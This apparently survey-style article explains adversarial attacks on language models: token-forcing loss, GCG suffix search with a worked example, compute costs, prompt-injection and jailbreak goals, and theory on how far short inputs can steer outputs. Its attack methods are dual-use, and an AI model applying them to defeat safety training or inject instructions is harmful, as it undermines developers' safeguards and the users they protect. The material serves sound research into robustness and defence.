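# Cheap attacks on next-token prediction in transformer language models

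## How a language model picks its next token, and what an attack on it costs

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing to predict what comes next, and most then train it further to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Chatbots, coding assistants and the agents that read people's email run on such models, nearly all of which use some version of the transformer, a design from 2017. A transformer language model produces its reply one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. Someone who can change that earlier text, even by adding a few odd-looking words, can therefore change the reply.

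Image-recognition researchers already knew in the early 2010s that tiny changes to a picture could make a network mislabel it. Text proved harder to attack automatically because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by tiny amounts. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a search method that finds short disruptive strings for language models with some reliability. Attacks of this kind often take minutes or hours on one graphics processor.

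### From text to a choice of token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Software splits the input into tokens and replaces each one with its index in the vocabulary. The model then replaces each index with an embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers that it learned in training.

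These vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between positions. For each token, the model weights every earlier token by its relevance and adds a weighted average of their vectors to the token's own. A feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. Nothing in these layers separates commands from other text. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a pasted web page all arrive as vectors in one sequence, and the markers that show who is speaking are also tokens in that sequence.

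After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p(i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Under greedy decoding the model writes the token with the highest probability, appends it to the text and starts again.

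Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the vocabulary has three tokens: *mat*, *rug* and *violin*, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. Now suppose an attacker inserts a few tokens earlier in the text, which raises the logit of *violin* by 3 and leaves the other two unchanged.

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
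|---|---|---|---|---|
| *mat* | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.24 |
| *rug* | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.09 |
| *violin* | 0 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.67 |

The model now picks *violin*. Any increase above 2 in that token's logit would have had the same result, because greedy decoding depends only on the ranking. An attack can also work by lowering the logits of competing tokens. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so lowering *mat* and *rug* by 3 each instead would have given exactly the same probabilities.

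Many systems instead draw the next token at random according to the probabilities. Then *violin* appears 9% of the time without any attack, and someone who asks ten times has a 61% chance of seeing it at least once. So an attack success rate means little without the decoding rule and the number of tries.

### The token-forcing loss

Attackers need a measure of progress that changes before the output does. The usual one is the token-forcing loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target. In the example, the loss for *violin* falls from 2.4 to 0.4, where zero would mean the model was certain to pick *violin*. When the attacker has raised the logit only to 1.9, greedy decoding still picks *mat*, but the loss has already dropped to 0.9, and a search procedure can use that drop to guide its next steps.

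A longer target works the same way. The probability of a whole text is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for an input x and a target of T tokens the loss is

L(x) = −[log p(t_1 | x) + log p(t_2 | x, t_1) + … + log p(t_T | x, t_1, …, t_(T−1))]

*Claudini* (2026), a study in which AI agents wrote new attack algorithms, uses this form. Here x stands for everything the model receives, which is the system prompt, the user's query and the adversarial suffix (the short string that the attacker optimises). If the three tokens of a target have probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the target has a combined probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02.

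Each term is computed with the earlier target tokens already in place, so an attack can have a low average loss and still fail. If nine target tokens have probability 0.99 and one has 0.3, the average loss is only 0.13. But if a rival token has a probability above 0.3 at the weak position, greedy decoding picks another token instead of the target, and the probabilities computed for later target tokens no longer apply. A total loss below 0.69 guarantees success under greedy decoding, because every target token then has a probability above one half.

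It also matters whether a paper reports total or average loss. The formula above gives a total, while Kaplan and colleagues typically average over tokens. For a ten-token target, a total loss of 2 means a typical probability of 0.82 per token, which is close to success, whereas an average loss of 2 means 0.14, which is far from it.

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. It can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so a perplexity of 1 means certainty, and a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 (a loss of 10.8 per token). The three-token target above has a perplexity of 1.4. Researchers also compute the perplexity of the attack string itself. Gibberish has a high perplexity, and some defences filter out high-perplexity inputs.

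### What an attacker may have

Someone who has a model's weights can run it privately and compute both the exact loss and its gradient, which measures how quickly the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly. This is white-box access, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model has it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines the term more strictly, as full knowledge of a system including its training data, and regards white-box attacks mainly as tests against a worst-case adversary. The language-model literature uses a looser definition. In *Claudini*, the attacker needs gradients from the target model but no knowledge of how its developers trained it.

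The black-box attacker, at the other end, has minimal or no knowledge of the system by NIST's definition, but may be able to send it queries. Some services return probabilities along with the text, and an attacker who raised the logit of *violin* from 0 to 1.9 would see the loss fall and keep the change. Other services return only text. The output there would be *mat* both before and after the same change, so the attacker has to search with little feedback or prepare the attack on another model. NIST also describes grey-box attackers, who might, for instance, know the architecture but not the parameters.

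Other attackers can tamper with the model, so they don't need to search for a clever input. NIST lists control of some training data, of the model's parameters and of the source code as separate capabilities. An attacker who can edit the weights can add the 3 to *violin* directly. A backdoor attack typically uses control of both the training data and the input. The attacker plants training examples so that a chosen trigger produces a chosen output, and later puts the trigger in the input.

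### What an attacker may want

Forcing an exact token or string is the cleanest goal to study because anyone can check the result by comparing two pieces of text. In one test in *Claudini*, the attack must force targets of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, using a 15-token suffix as the only input. The attack can't rely on meaning, because no context makes a random sequence a natural continuation.

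Flipping a classification tends to be easier. If a company uses a language model to label mail as spam or not spam, only the tokens for those labels matter, and the wrong label often starts with a fairly high probability. In the example, raising *rug* above *mat* takes an increase of just over 1, compared with more than 2 for *violin*.

Prompt injection is a failure because untrusted text determines the model's reply, even if the reply is harmless. *Claudini* tests it on 50 ordinary instructions, with the instruction in the part of the input meant for the user and an adversarial string in the part meant for untrusted material, such as a retrieved document. The attack succeeds if the model writes the harmless word "Hacked" instead of carrying out the instruction.

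A jailbreak aims at output that the developers trained the model to refuse, and many different replies would count as success. Zou and colleagues therefore force only an opening in which the model agrees to the request and restates it, because they expect a reply that starts this way will usually go on to comply. They don't force just the first word, since a suffix could produce "Sure" by changing the subject and asking for a joke. A person or another model must then judge whether the rest of the reply is what the attacker wanted. Against Vicuna, an open chat model, their method produced 88 of 100 exact target strings but 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. Token-forcing results are good evidence about how far an input can steer a model, but only indirect evidence about jailbreaks.

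### Counting the cost

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. Running text through a model once is a forward pass. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight coding model, explains that each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token during this pass. A model with N parameters therefore uses about 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens. For 7 billion parameters and 100 tokens, that is 2 × 7 × 10^9 × 100, or 1.4 × 10^12 FLOPs.

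Most attack papers take this estimate from Kaplan and colleagues, who leave embeddings out of N and drop an attention term that grows with the length of the text. The missing term is negligible for short prompts, adding about 0.2% at 100 tokens in a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, a common configuration at around 7 billion parameters. For a token at the end of a 100,000-token context, it would be about twice the part that the formula counts, so the formula badly understates the computation needed for an attack hidden in a book-length document.

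Computing gradients takes a backward pass. In training, this uses about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes gradients for the weights as well as the inputs. An attacker who only changes the input doesn't need the weight gradients, so *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) estimates about 4NL for a forward pass plus an input-only backward pass, compared with 6NL in training. *Claudini* and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) count backward passes at the full training rate, so they overestimate the compute an attack uses. The error is small for GCG because each step has one backward pass and a hundred or more forward passes, each on a different candidate string.

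"Low compute" in this field means roughly 10^17 to 10^18 FLOPs per attack, or less. *Claudini* allows 10^17 FLOPs for forcing random tokens. For the "Hacked" test, it allows 10^17 on an 8-billion-parameter model and 10^18 on a 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller limit is enough for about 70,000 of the forward passes worked out above. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* expresses attack compute as a fraction of the model's training compute, which allows a fair comparison between model sizes. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens takes about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOPs, or about 126,000 times the smaller limit.

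This takes very little processor time. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) timed a GCG step with 512 candidates at about 1.3 seconds on an H100, a data-centre processor made by Nvidia. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) put the average GCG step against an 8-billion-parameter model at 3.3 × 10^14 FLOPs. The two set-ups are not identical, but together they suggest that 10^17 FLOPs is enough for around 300 steps, which would take under seven minutes. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the going rate for completed H100 rentals in mid-October 2026 at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53. At those prices, the attack would cost 30 to 40 cents. At the same speed, 10^18 FLOPs would cost three or four dollars, though a 70-billion-parameter model at its usual precision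 needs more than one H100.

Smaller jobs can run on cheaper hardware. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) ran ten steps of GCG on each of 200 prompts in 3 to 10 hours on a single L40S, a less powerful Nvidia card. One rental firm charged $0.97 an hour for that card in October 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*), so each prompt would cost at most five cents.

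Papers often state an attacker's budget in queries or steps rather than FLOPs, which can be badly misleading because steps of different attacks use very different amounts of compute. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* puts one step of PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt, at 9.7 × 10^13 FLOPs. It puts a step of AutoDAN, which uses a model to mutate prompts, at 1.6 × 10^15, over 16 times as much. Asking the model for another 256-token reply takes 3.8 × 10^12, so a single GCG step uses as much compute as more than 80 further replies. Ehghaghi and colleagues found three attacks that all succeeded on every prompt within ten steps against a version of the model Tulu 3 without safety training. Yet GCG used 6.4 times as much compute as ready-made prompt templates to reach a 50% success rate. The researchers therefore propose plotting success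 against cumulative FLOPs. Query counts are still useful for attacks on a hosted service, where each query gives the provider a chance to notice, a risk that an attacker with a private copy of the weights does not run.

FLOPs are an incomplete measure too, because they don't reflect memory limits or delays and cover only the work that somebody chose to count. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) includes every auxiliary model in the total, such as one that judges the replies, but notes that a look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would still count as an attack of zero FLOPs. Some published methods start from prompts or suffixes that other people had already worked out, so their reported totals omit that earlier work. These prompts and suffixes may also stop working before long, since developers can patch newer models against strings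 they have seen.

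## Theory: how much of the output a short input can dictate

A search for an adversarial string may fail because no such string exists for the given target and number of added tokens. Researchers have investigated when such strings exist by using control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how far inputs can steer a system, and by counting the inputs an attacker can choose from.

### Reachable outputs

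Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat a language model as a system to control. They fix part of the text, such as the opening of an encyclopedia article, and add up to k tokens in front of it. The model then continues the text under greedy decoding. An output is reachable if some choice of added tokens makes the model produce it, and the reachable set contains all such outputs. This set depends on the fixed text and never shrinks as k increases.

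There are too many texts and prompts to map the whole set, so the researchers define k-ε controllability on a list of test cases, each of which pairs a fixed text with a target. A model is k-ε controllable on that list if adding at most k tokens to the text is enough to produce the target in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the cases. With k = 10 and ε = 0.03, ten tokens are enough in at least 97% of cases.

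They tested three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, on fixed texts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia. To find prompts of up to three tokens, they tried every token in the vocabulary, kept the best one, and then searched the same way for a token to put before it. For 4, 6, 8 and 10 tokens they used GCG. The table gives the share of targets they reached with at most ten added tokens.

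| Target | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest tokens | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The first row is less impressive than it looks because developers train models to predict exactly that token, so it often starts near the top of the ranking and needs only a small increase in its score to rank first. The last row is better evidence of an attacker's power over arbitrary words, though it rests on 616 cases and one model.

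Adding four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens in the vocabulary the most likely to come next. Among the random targets that the search reached, a token's original rank hardly predicted how long the prompt had to be. The starting loss was only a slightly better predictor. Targets with a very low loss never needed a long prompt, but above that level the loss predicted prompt length poorly.

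### Why a failed search proves little

Finding one working prompt proves that a target is reachable, but a search can fail even when such a prompt exists, because it tries almost none of the possibilities. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are about 1.5 × 10^48 strings of ten tokens. Each GCG run tried about 26,000 strings (34 rounds of 768 candidates) and took around two minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre processor. So 46% is a lower bound, and a better search might reach many of the targets that this one missed.

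Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* that it is NP-complete to decide whether any prompt within a length limit makes a transformer give a chosen answer, even for a single question under greedy decoding. A proposed prompt is quick to check, but no known method can find one, or confirm that none exists, in reasonable time for every possible model and target. The proof relies on transformers specially built to encode hard logic puzzles, so this worst-case result doesn't mean that ordinary models are hard to attack, and GCG often succeeds on them within minutes.

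Random sampling can support a firmer claim that inputs cannot produce certain outputs. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how many samples this takes. If replies fall into ten categories, the formula shows that 104 randomly drawn inputs are enough to be 95% sure of having seen every category that at least 5% of inputs produce. In one of the paper's tests, models were asked to write stories at a requested level of formality, with feedback over five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could cover the full range of formality from most starting points, but SmolLM3-3B could not.

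The guarantee applies only to the distribution of inputs that the tester chose. This is useful to a developer who wants to know what ordinary users can get a model to do, but much less useful against attackers, whose optimised suffix might be one string in 10^40, too rare for random sampling to find.

### A bound on one attention layer

Bhargava and colleagues prove that no prompt can produce certain outputs from a single attention layer. The attacker supplies k of the vectors that the layer averages and tries to get particular output vectors, Y*, at the positions of the fixed text.

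First, compute what the layer would produce at position i from the fixed text alone. Part of that vector points along the desired output, and the rest is at right angles to it. This second, misaligned part, written Y⊥, is the obstacle, since the attacker's tokens have to cancel it completely. The theorem states that Y* is unreachable if, at any position i,

‖Y⊥,i‖ > k γ_i

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and

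γ_i = (e^α / g_i) σ_v M_u, with α = σ_q σ_key M_u M_x / √d_key

The symbols have the following meanings:

- M_u is the length of the attacker's longest input vector, and M_x is the same for the fixed text.
- σ_q, σ_key and σ_v are the most that the layer's query, key and value matrices can stretch a vector (their largest singular values). The query and key matrices determine how much attention each token gets, and the value matrix determines what content it passes on.
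- d_key is the number of entries in a key vector.
- e^α is the largest raw attention weight that one attacker token can attract.
- g_i is the total raw attention weight that position i gives to the fixed text.

The formula follows from how attention is divided between the attacker's tokens and the fixed text. The attacker's tokens can receive a total raw weight of at most k e^α, while the fixed text receives g_i. The attacker's share of the average is then at most k e^α / (g_i + k e^α), and the vector they contribute has length at most σ_v M_u times that share. The fixed text keeps a share of at least g_i / (g_i + k e^α). If the misaligned part, scaled by the fixed text's share, is still longer than any vector the attacker can contribute, no prompt can cancel it. Both shares have the same denominator, so it drops out of the comparison and leaves the inequality above.

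Suppose the misaligned part has length 3 and γ_i is 0.4. Seven tokens can't be enough, because 7 × 0.4 is only 2.8. With eight tokens the threshold rises to 3.2 and the theorem no longer rules anything out, though success isn't guaranteed either. A fixed text that attracts more attention has a larger g_i, which lowers the threshold and makes control harder. (A remark in the paper's appendix has this the wrong way round.)

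The bound can be very loose. It assumes that the attacker's tokens perfectly match what the layer attends to, whereas real tokens will usually have far less influence. The threshold also grows exponentially with α, so an α of 10 multiplies it by 22,000.

A bound on one layer also doesn't bound a whole model. The layer's output passes through feed-forward steps and often dozens of further layers, and Bhargava and colleagues leave the combined effect of these as an open problem. From the second layer on, the vectors at the fixed positions carry information from the attacker's tokens, so they are no longer fixed. The attacker can also use any final vector that gives the target token the highest logit, and there may be many ways to produce one.

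*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a language model as a system that evolves along four axes: across the tokens of the text, through the layers, from one generated token to the next, and from one exchange with the user to the next. The attention theorem covers the first axis within a single layer.

Most modern transformers rescale the vectors before each step, a design known as Pre-LayerNorm. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that whole networks built this way can produce any output vector, given the right continuous input. This result favours the attacker, but it doesn't contradict the attention theorem, which caps the length of the attacker's vectors and holds the rest of the text fixed. The proof also doesn't show that a suitable prompt exists, since a vocabulary supplies only a finite set of vectors.

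### The dimension argument

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens* (Fort, 2025) compares how much an attacker controls with how much of the output the attacker wants to dictate, without considering the model's internal workings. The idea comes from image recognition. A standard image for the ImageNet benchmark consists of 150,528 numbers, while the classifier chooses among only 1,000 labels. With so many numbers to adjust and so few possible labels, some small adjustment will probably produce the label the attacker wants.

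With a language model, researchers can vary both how much of the input the attacker controls and how much output the attack must dictate. A target of t tokens is one of V^t possible sequences, where V is the size of the vocabulary, so it takes t log2 V bits to specify. On the input side, Fort lets the attacker change activations, the vectors inside the model, rather than the tokens. In the main experiments these are the embeddings, before the first layer has processed them. Each vector has d numbers stored with p bits of precision, so the attacker controls a × d × p bits, where a is the number of vectors under attack.

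Fort then assumes that it takes χ bits of input control to dictate one bit of output, and calls χ the attack resistance. The longest target that the attacker can force is then

t_max = κa, with κ = dp / (χ log2 V)

The attack multiplier κ is the number of output tokens that an attacker can dictate per attacked vector, so doubling the number of attacked vectors should double the length of the target output.

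To test this, Fort gave models random tokens as context and random tokens as a target, and adjusted the first *a* vectors for 300 steps of gradient descent. The score was the share of target tokens that the model ranked first, with the earlier target tokens already in place. Fort defined t_max as the target length at which this share fell to 50%.

Pythia-70m, the smallest of a series of open research models, has vectors of 512 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. Its t_max was about 25 tokens with one attacked vector, 53 with two, 103 with four and 187 with eight. This growth is nearly linear, with a fitted slope κ of 24.2 tokens per vector. One vector holds 512 × 16 = 8,192 bits, and specifying one output token takes 15.6 bits. The attacker therefore has to control χ = 8,192 / (24.2 × 15.6) ≈ 22 bits of the input for each bit of the output.

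| Model | Parameters | Vector size d | Multiplier κ | Resistance χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70m | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160m | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410m | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
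| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |

Across the Pythia models, χ stays between 15 and 25 while the number of parameters grows 40-fold. This supports the argument fairly well, but dimension can't be the whole explanation. Phi-1 and Phi-1.5 have the same number of parameters and the same vector size, yet Phi-1 is almost twice as resistant. Pythia-2.8b has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4b but a lower multiplier, although the simple law with a constant χ predicts a higher one. All eight models are also small by current standards, so χ could well differ in the models people now use.

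Other variations fitted the law well. On Pythia-1.4b, Fort let the attacker change only a fraction of the numbers in each vector, or required one change to work on up to eight different texts at once. In both cases, the length of the target the attacker could dictate shrank in proportion. On Pythia-70m, up to 100 random tokens between the attacked vector and the target made no visible difference. With 2,000 tokens in between, one vector still controlled about eight output tokens.

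One demonstration used the text "A simple math problem: 1 + 2 =". Changing 25 of the 1,024 numbers in the vector for "A" made the model answer "turtle", and changing all 1,024 made it recite a 40-token poem.

At t_max, half of the target tokens are still wrong on average, so the longest target that an attacker could force without error is shorter than t_max. The claim that an attacker can dictate hundreds of tokens exactly therefore needs some qualification.

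Most attackers can't set activations directly. Fort suggests they might be able to in some retrieval systems, which insert documents as vectors rather than as text, and in some models that insert images the same way. Someone who can only upload a picture has less freedom than the experiment allowed, because the picture has to pass through an image encoder first.

### From activations to tokens

On Pythia-70m, an attacker controls 15.6 bits by choosing one token and 8,192 bits by setting one vector, so the dimension argument predicts that token attacks will be about 525 times weaker than vector attacks.

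Fort tested this on Pythia-70m with random contexts of 40 tokens. The search replaced the first tokens of the context one at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. Reaching the 50% mark took 11.7 input tokens for a one-token target, 16.7 for two tokens and 33.4 for four. Fort averaged these results to about 8 input tokens per forced output token. This average weights each result by the square of its error, which gives the most weight to the least precise result. Weighting by the inverse square, as is usual, would give a figure closer to 10.

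With Fort's figure of 8, token attacks are about 200 times weaker than activation attacks. The predicted factor was 525, so the match is good for such a simple theory. The attacker needs about 8 bits of input per bit of output when choosing tokens and 22 when changing activations. This difference may arise because the model was trained only on tokens, not arbitrary vectors. It may also arise because the calculation counts all 16 bits of every number in a vector. If the model effectively used only about six of them, the two resistances would be equal.

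Fort's result for single tokens is close to that of Bhargava and colleagues. Fort needed about 12 tokens for a 50% chance of forcing one random token on a model with 70 million parameters. Bhargava and colleagues reached 46% with at most 10 tokens on a model 100 times larger. The agreement may be partly luck, because the studies used different searches, vocabularies and kinds of context. A stronger search could reduce the number of tokens needed in both cases.

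The search in Fort's test took little compute. Trying 50,304 tokens at each of 12 positions takes about 600,000 forward passes. With a 40-token text and a model this small, those passes use roughly 3 × 10^15 FLOPs, about a thirtieth of the smaller budget in *Claudini*.

### Limits on longer targets

Counting can also prove that some outputs are impossible. A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^k prompts of length k, and each prompt produces one output under greedy decoding. With a vocabulary of 50,257, a 15-token suffix added to a fixed prompt can therefore reach at most one in 3 × 10^23 of all 20-token sequences. Even with random sampling, a sequence that no prompt can produce under greedy decoding can never have a probability above one half, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*

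The same counting argument doesn't rule out forcing shorter targets. It allows a 15-token suffix to force ten random tokens, the task in *Claudini*, whereas Fort's ratio for Pythia-70m implies that this would take about 80 suffix tokens. It would even allow one input token to force one output token. The gap between one input token per output token and about ten must come from the way models map inputs to outputs, and from searches that miss strings that would work.

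Meyer and colleagues extend the count to attackers who can set vectors freely. Because computers store numbers with finite precision, each of the d numbers in a vector has only some number q of distinguishable values. So m vectors offer at most q^(dm) different inputs, and some sequences of n tokens must be out of reach once

n > m × d log q / log V

Beyond that length, each extra token divides the maximum share of reachable sequences by V. If q corresponds to p bits, this threshold is Fort's law with χ = 1, the case in which no control is wasted.

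They tested the prediction on Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a few free vectors and counted a success only if the model then generated the entire target by itself, a stricter test than Fort's. In the detailed results for one Qwen model, with one to five vectors, success stayed high up to a certain target length and then dropped sharply. That length grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. It was longer for passages from books than for random strings, presumably because the model has already learned much of what makes ordinary text predictable.

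The simplest version of the bound was 8 to 20 times higher than the measured lengths. It assumes that a model's vectors fill the whole available space and that every token occupies an equal part of it. More realistic assumptions reduced the gap to 5 to 11 times. The linear relationship is therefore well supported, but architecture alone gives only a rough estimate of how long a target an attacker can force.

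A prompt's effect also depends on its length relative to the rest of the text. Yu and colleagues proved that its effect on the average loss fades when the answer is much longer than the prompt, because each new token of the answer dilutes it. When the prompt is much longer than both the question and the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. This is a problem for someone who wants a useful reply, but it may be what an attacker wants. The attention theorem includes a version of this effect, since the attacker's maximum share of attention approaches 100% as k grows. But these proofs concern texts beyond some unspecified length, so they don't establish how strong a 20-token suffix will be.

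### Steering behaviour instead of exact words

Many attackers want a certain kind of reply and don't care about the exact words. For this case, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under their assumptions, some prompt will bring out any bad behaviour that training makes rare but doesn't remove.

They give each sentence a score from −1 to +1 for a behaviour such as politeness, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

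P = w P− + (1 − w) P+

P− is a badly behaved component, P+ is a well-behaved one, and w (α in the paper) is the weight of P− before any prompt. P− could be, for example, the text of a model that imitates only the rudest writers in its training data. A prompt made of rude sentences is more probable under P− than under P+, so it shifts weight towards P−, just as evidence shifts belief under Bayes' rule. Each further rude sentence multiplies the odds in favour of P− by about e^β or more, where β measures how easy it is to tell the components apart.

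The main theorem guarantees that a prompt exists with a length, in sentences, of

(log(1/w) + log(1/τ) + log 4) / β

This prompt brings the expected score within τ of the bad component's level. The suggested values for the Llama models studied are 18 to 30 for log(1/w) and 5 to 20 for β. With log(1/w) = 20 (a weight of about two in a billion), β = 10 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the behaviour a million times rarer would add only 1.4 sentences, because the length depends on the logarithm of w.

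Common safeguards force the attacker to write a longer prompt, but they don't make the attack impossible. If the developer puts instructions to behave well at the start, the attacker's prompt has to grow in proportion to their length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to outweigh the model's own polite replies. If the system generates n replies and shows only the best-behaved one, the prompt has to grow by log(n)/β, which is 0.7 sentences for a thousand replies in the example above.

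The researchers tested the mechanism on the safety-trained Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract a real P− from it, so they fine-tuned a version of the model to behave badly and took sentences from that version. As they gave the chat model more of these sentences, its replies moved towards the bad behaviour. The number of sentences needed was close to the three predicted from their fitted values. An initial instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

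They also estimated β for a version without safety training and found it was about a fifth as large. From this they conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier for a prompt to single out.

The conclusion depends on the mixture assumption. Any distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem needs a bad part that stays bad after every possible prompt. That part must also stay distinguishable from the good one as the text grows, although an extension in the paper lets the difference shrink slowly. Softmax gives every sentence some probability, so a model could have a tiny chance of writing a rude sentence without containing such a part. The fine-tuned stand-in shows that the mechanism is plausible, but it can't show that the original model contains a bad part of this kind.

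The theorem also applies only to a model that has fixed weights and accepts any input. A filter could block a prompt full of abusive sentences, and a limit on input length could rule out the longest prompts. The prompts in the proof are ordinary sentences that display the unwanted behaviour, so the theory explains jailbreaks that work by example better than it explains the gibberish that GCG finds.

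Theory about training models to resist attacks is more encouraging for defenders. For a simplified kind of transformer, *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) derives a bound under which training suffixes only need to grow with the square root of the length of attack suffixes. Under this bound, if an attacker made suffixes 100 times longer, the defender would only need to train on suffixes ten times longer.

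## Experiments with access to gradients

There are too many possible suffixes to test them all, so an attacker needs a way to choose which ones to try. Anyone with the model's weights can use the gradient of the token-forcing loss for this. The gradient describes the effect of very small changes, but an attacker can only replace one token with another, so the gradient's predictions can be wrong. Gradient-guided attacks usually spend most of their compute checking these predictions.

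### From single letters to adversarial suffixes

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a news classifier that read text one character at a time. Each character was written as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that character and a 0 for every other. The gradient then has an entry for every possible character at each position. Replacing character a with character b changes the loss by roughly the entry for b minus the entry for a, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to rank every possible single-character change. Combined with a beam search, which develops several partial solutions in parallel, this estimate fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when an attack counted as a success only if the classifier was 90% confident in the wrong answer.

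Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) applied the same estimate to whole words and parts of words in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*. They averaged the gradient over many inputs to find strings that worked on almost any input. One target was a model that judged whether a second sentence follows from a first. Putting the word "nobody" in front of the second sentence made the model label 99.4% of the true inferences as contradictions. In the training data, "nobody" appeared mostly in contradictions, so the attack exploited a shortcut the model had learned.

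Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) developed the next method, *AutoPrompt*, to find out what fill-in-the-blank language models had already learned, rather than to attack them. Their search used the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, then ran the model with each one to measure its effect. With a prompt found this way, the model RoBERTa classified film reviews with 91% accuracy without further training, compared with 85% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

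GCG is very similar to AutoPrompt. AutoPrompt picks one position and tests replacements there, while GCG tests replacements across all positions and keeps the best. With the same number of candidates per step, this change raised the share of exact target strings that Zou and colleagues could make Vicuna produce from 25% to 88%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was harder to attack, the share rose from 3% to 57%.

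### One step of GCG

A GCG step starts with a forward and a backward pass, which give the gradient g of the loss with respect to the embedding at each position of the suffix. If the token now at a position has embedding e_c, the estimated effect of replacing it with a token whose embedding is e_v is

Δ ≈ (e_v − e_c) · g

HotFlip uses the same estimate. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one forward and one backward pass give 640,000 estimates.

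Suppose an attacker wants the model to write *violin* and controls two earlier tokens. Both start as exclamation marks, and the loss is 2.4. To keep the example small, the attacker can choose from only four other tokens. The numbers below are invented estimates of how much each swap would change the loss.

| New token | At position 1 | At position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *blue* | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| *bow* | −1.3 | −0.5 |
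| *door* | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| *string* | −1.1 | −1.5 |

The attacker shortlists the two most promising tokens at each position, which gives four candidate strings, and runs the model on all four.

| Candidate | Estimated loss | Real loss |
|---|---|---|
| *bow* ! | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| *string* ! | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| ! *bow* | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| ! *string* | 0.9 | 1.9 |

GCG keeps "*bow* !", which has the lowest real loss. A search that relied only on the estimates would have chosen "! *string*", as would AutoPrompt if it had happened to pick position 2. One swap with a good estimate, *string* at position 1, would have increased the loss. The next step needs a new gradient because adding *bow* has changed the effect of every other token.

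In Zou and colleagues' default settings, the shortlist has 256 tokens for each of 20 positions, or 5,120 possible swaps. GCG tests a random 512 of them, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats this for 500 steps. The published algorithm keeps the best candidate even if it is worse than the current string, so the loss can rise between steps. Each step changes only one token, so GCG can easily miss pairs of tokens that work only together.

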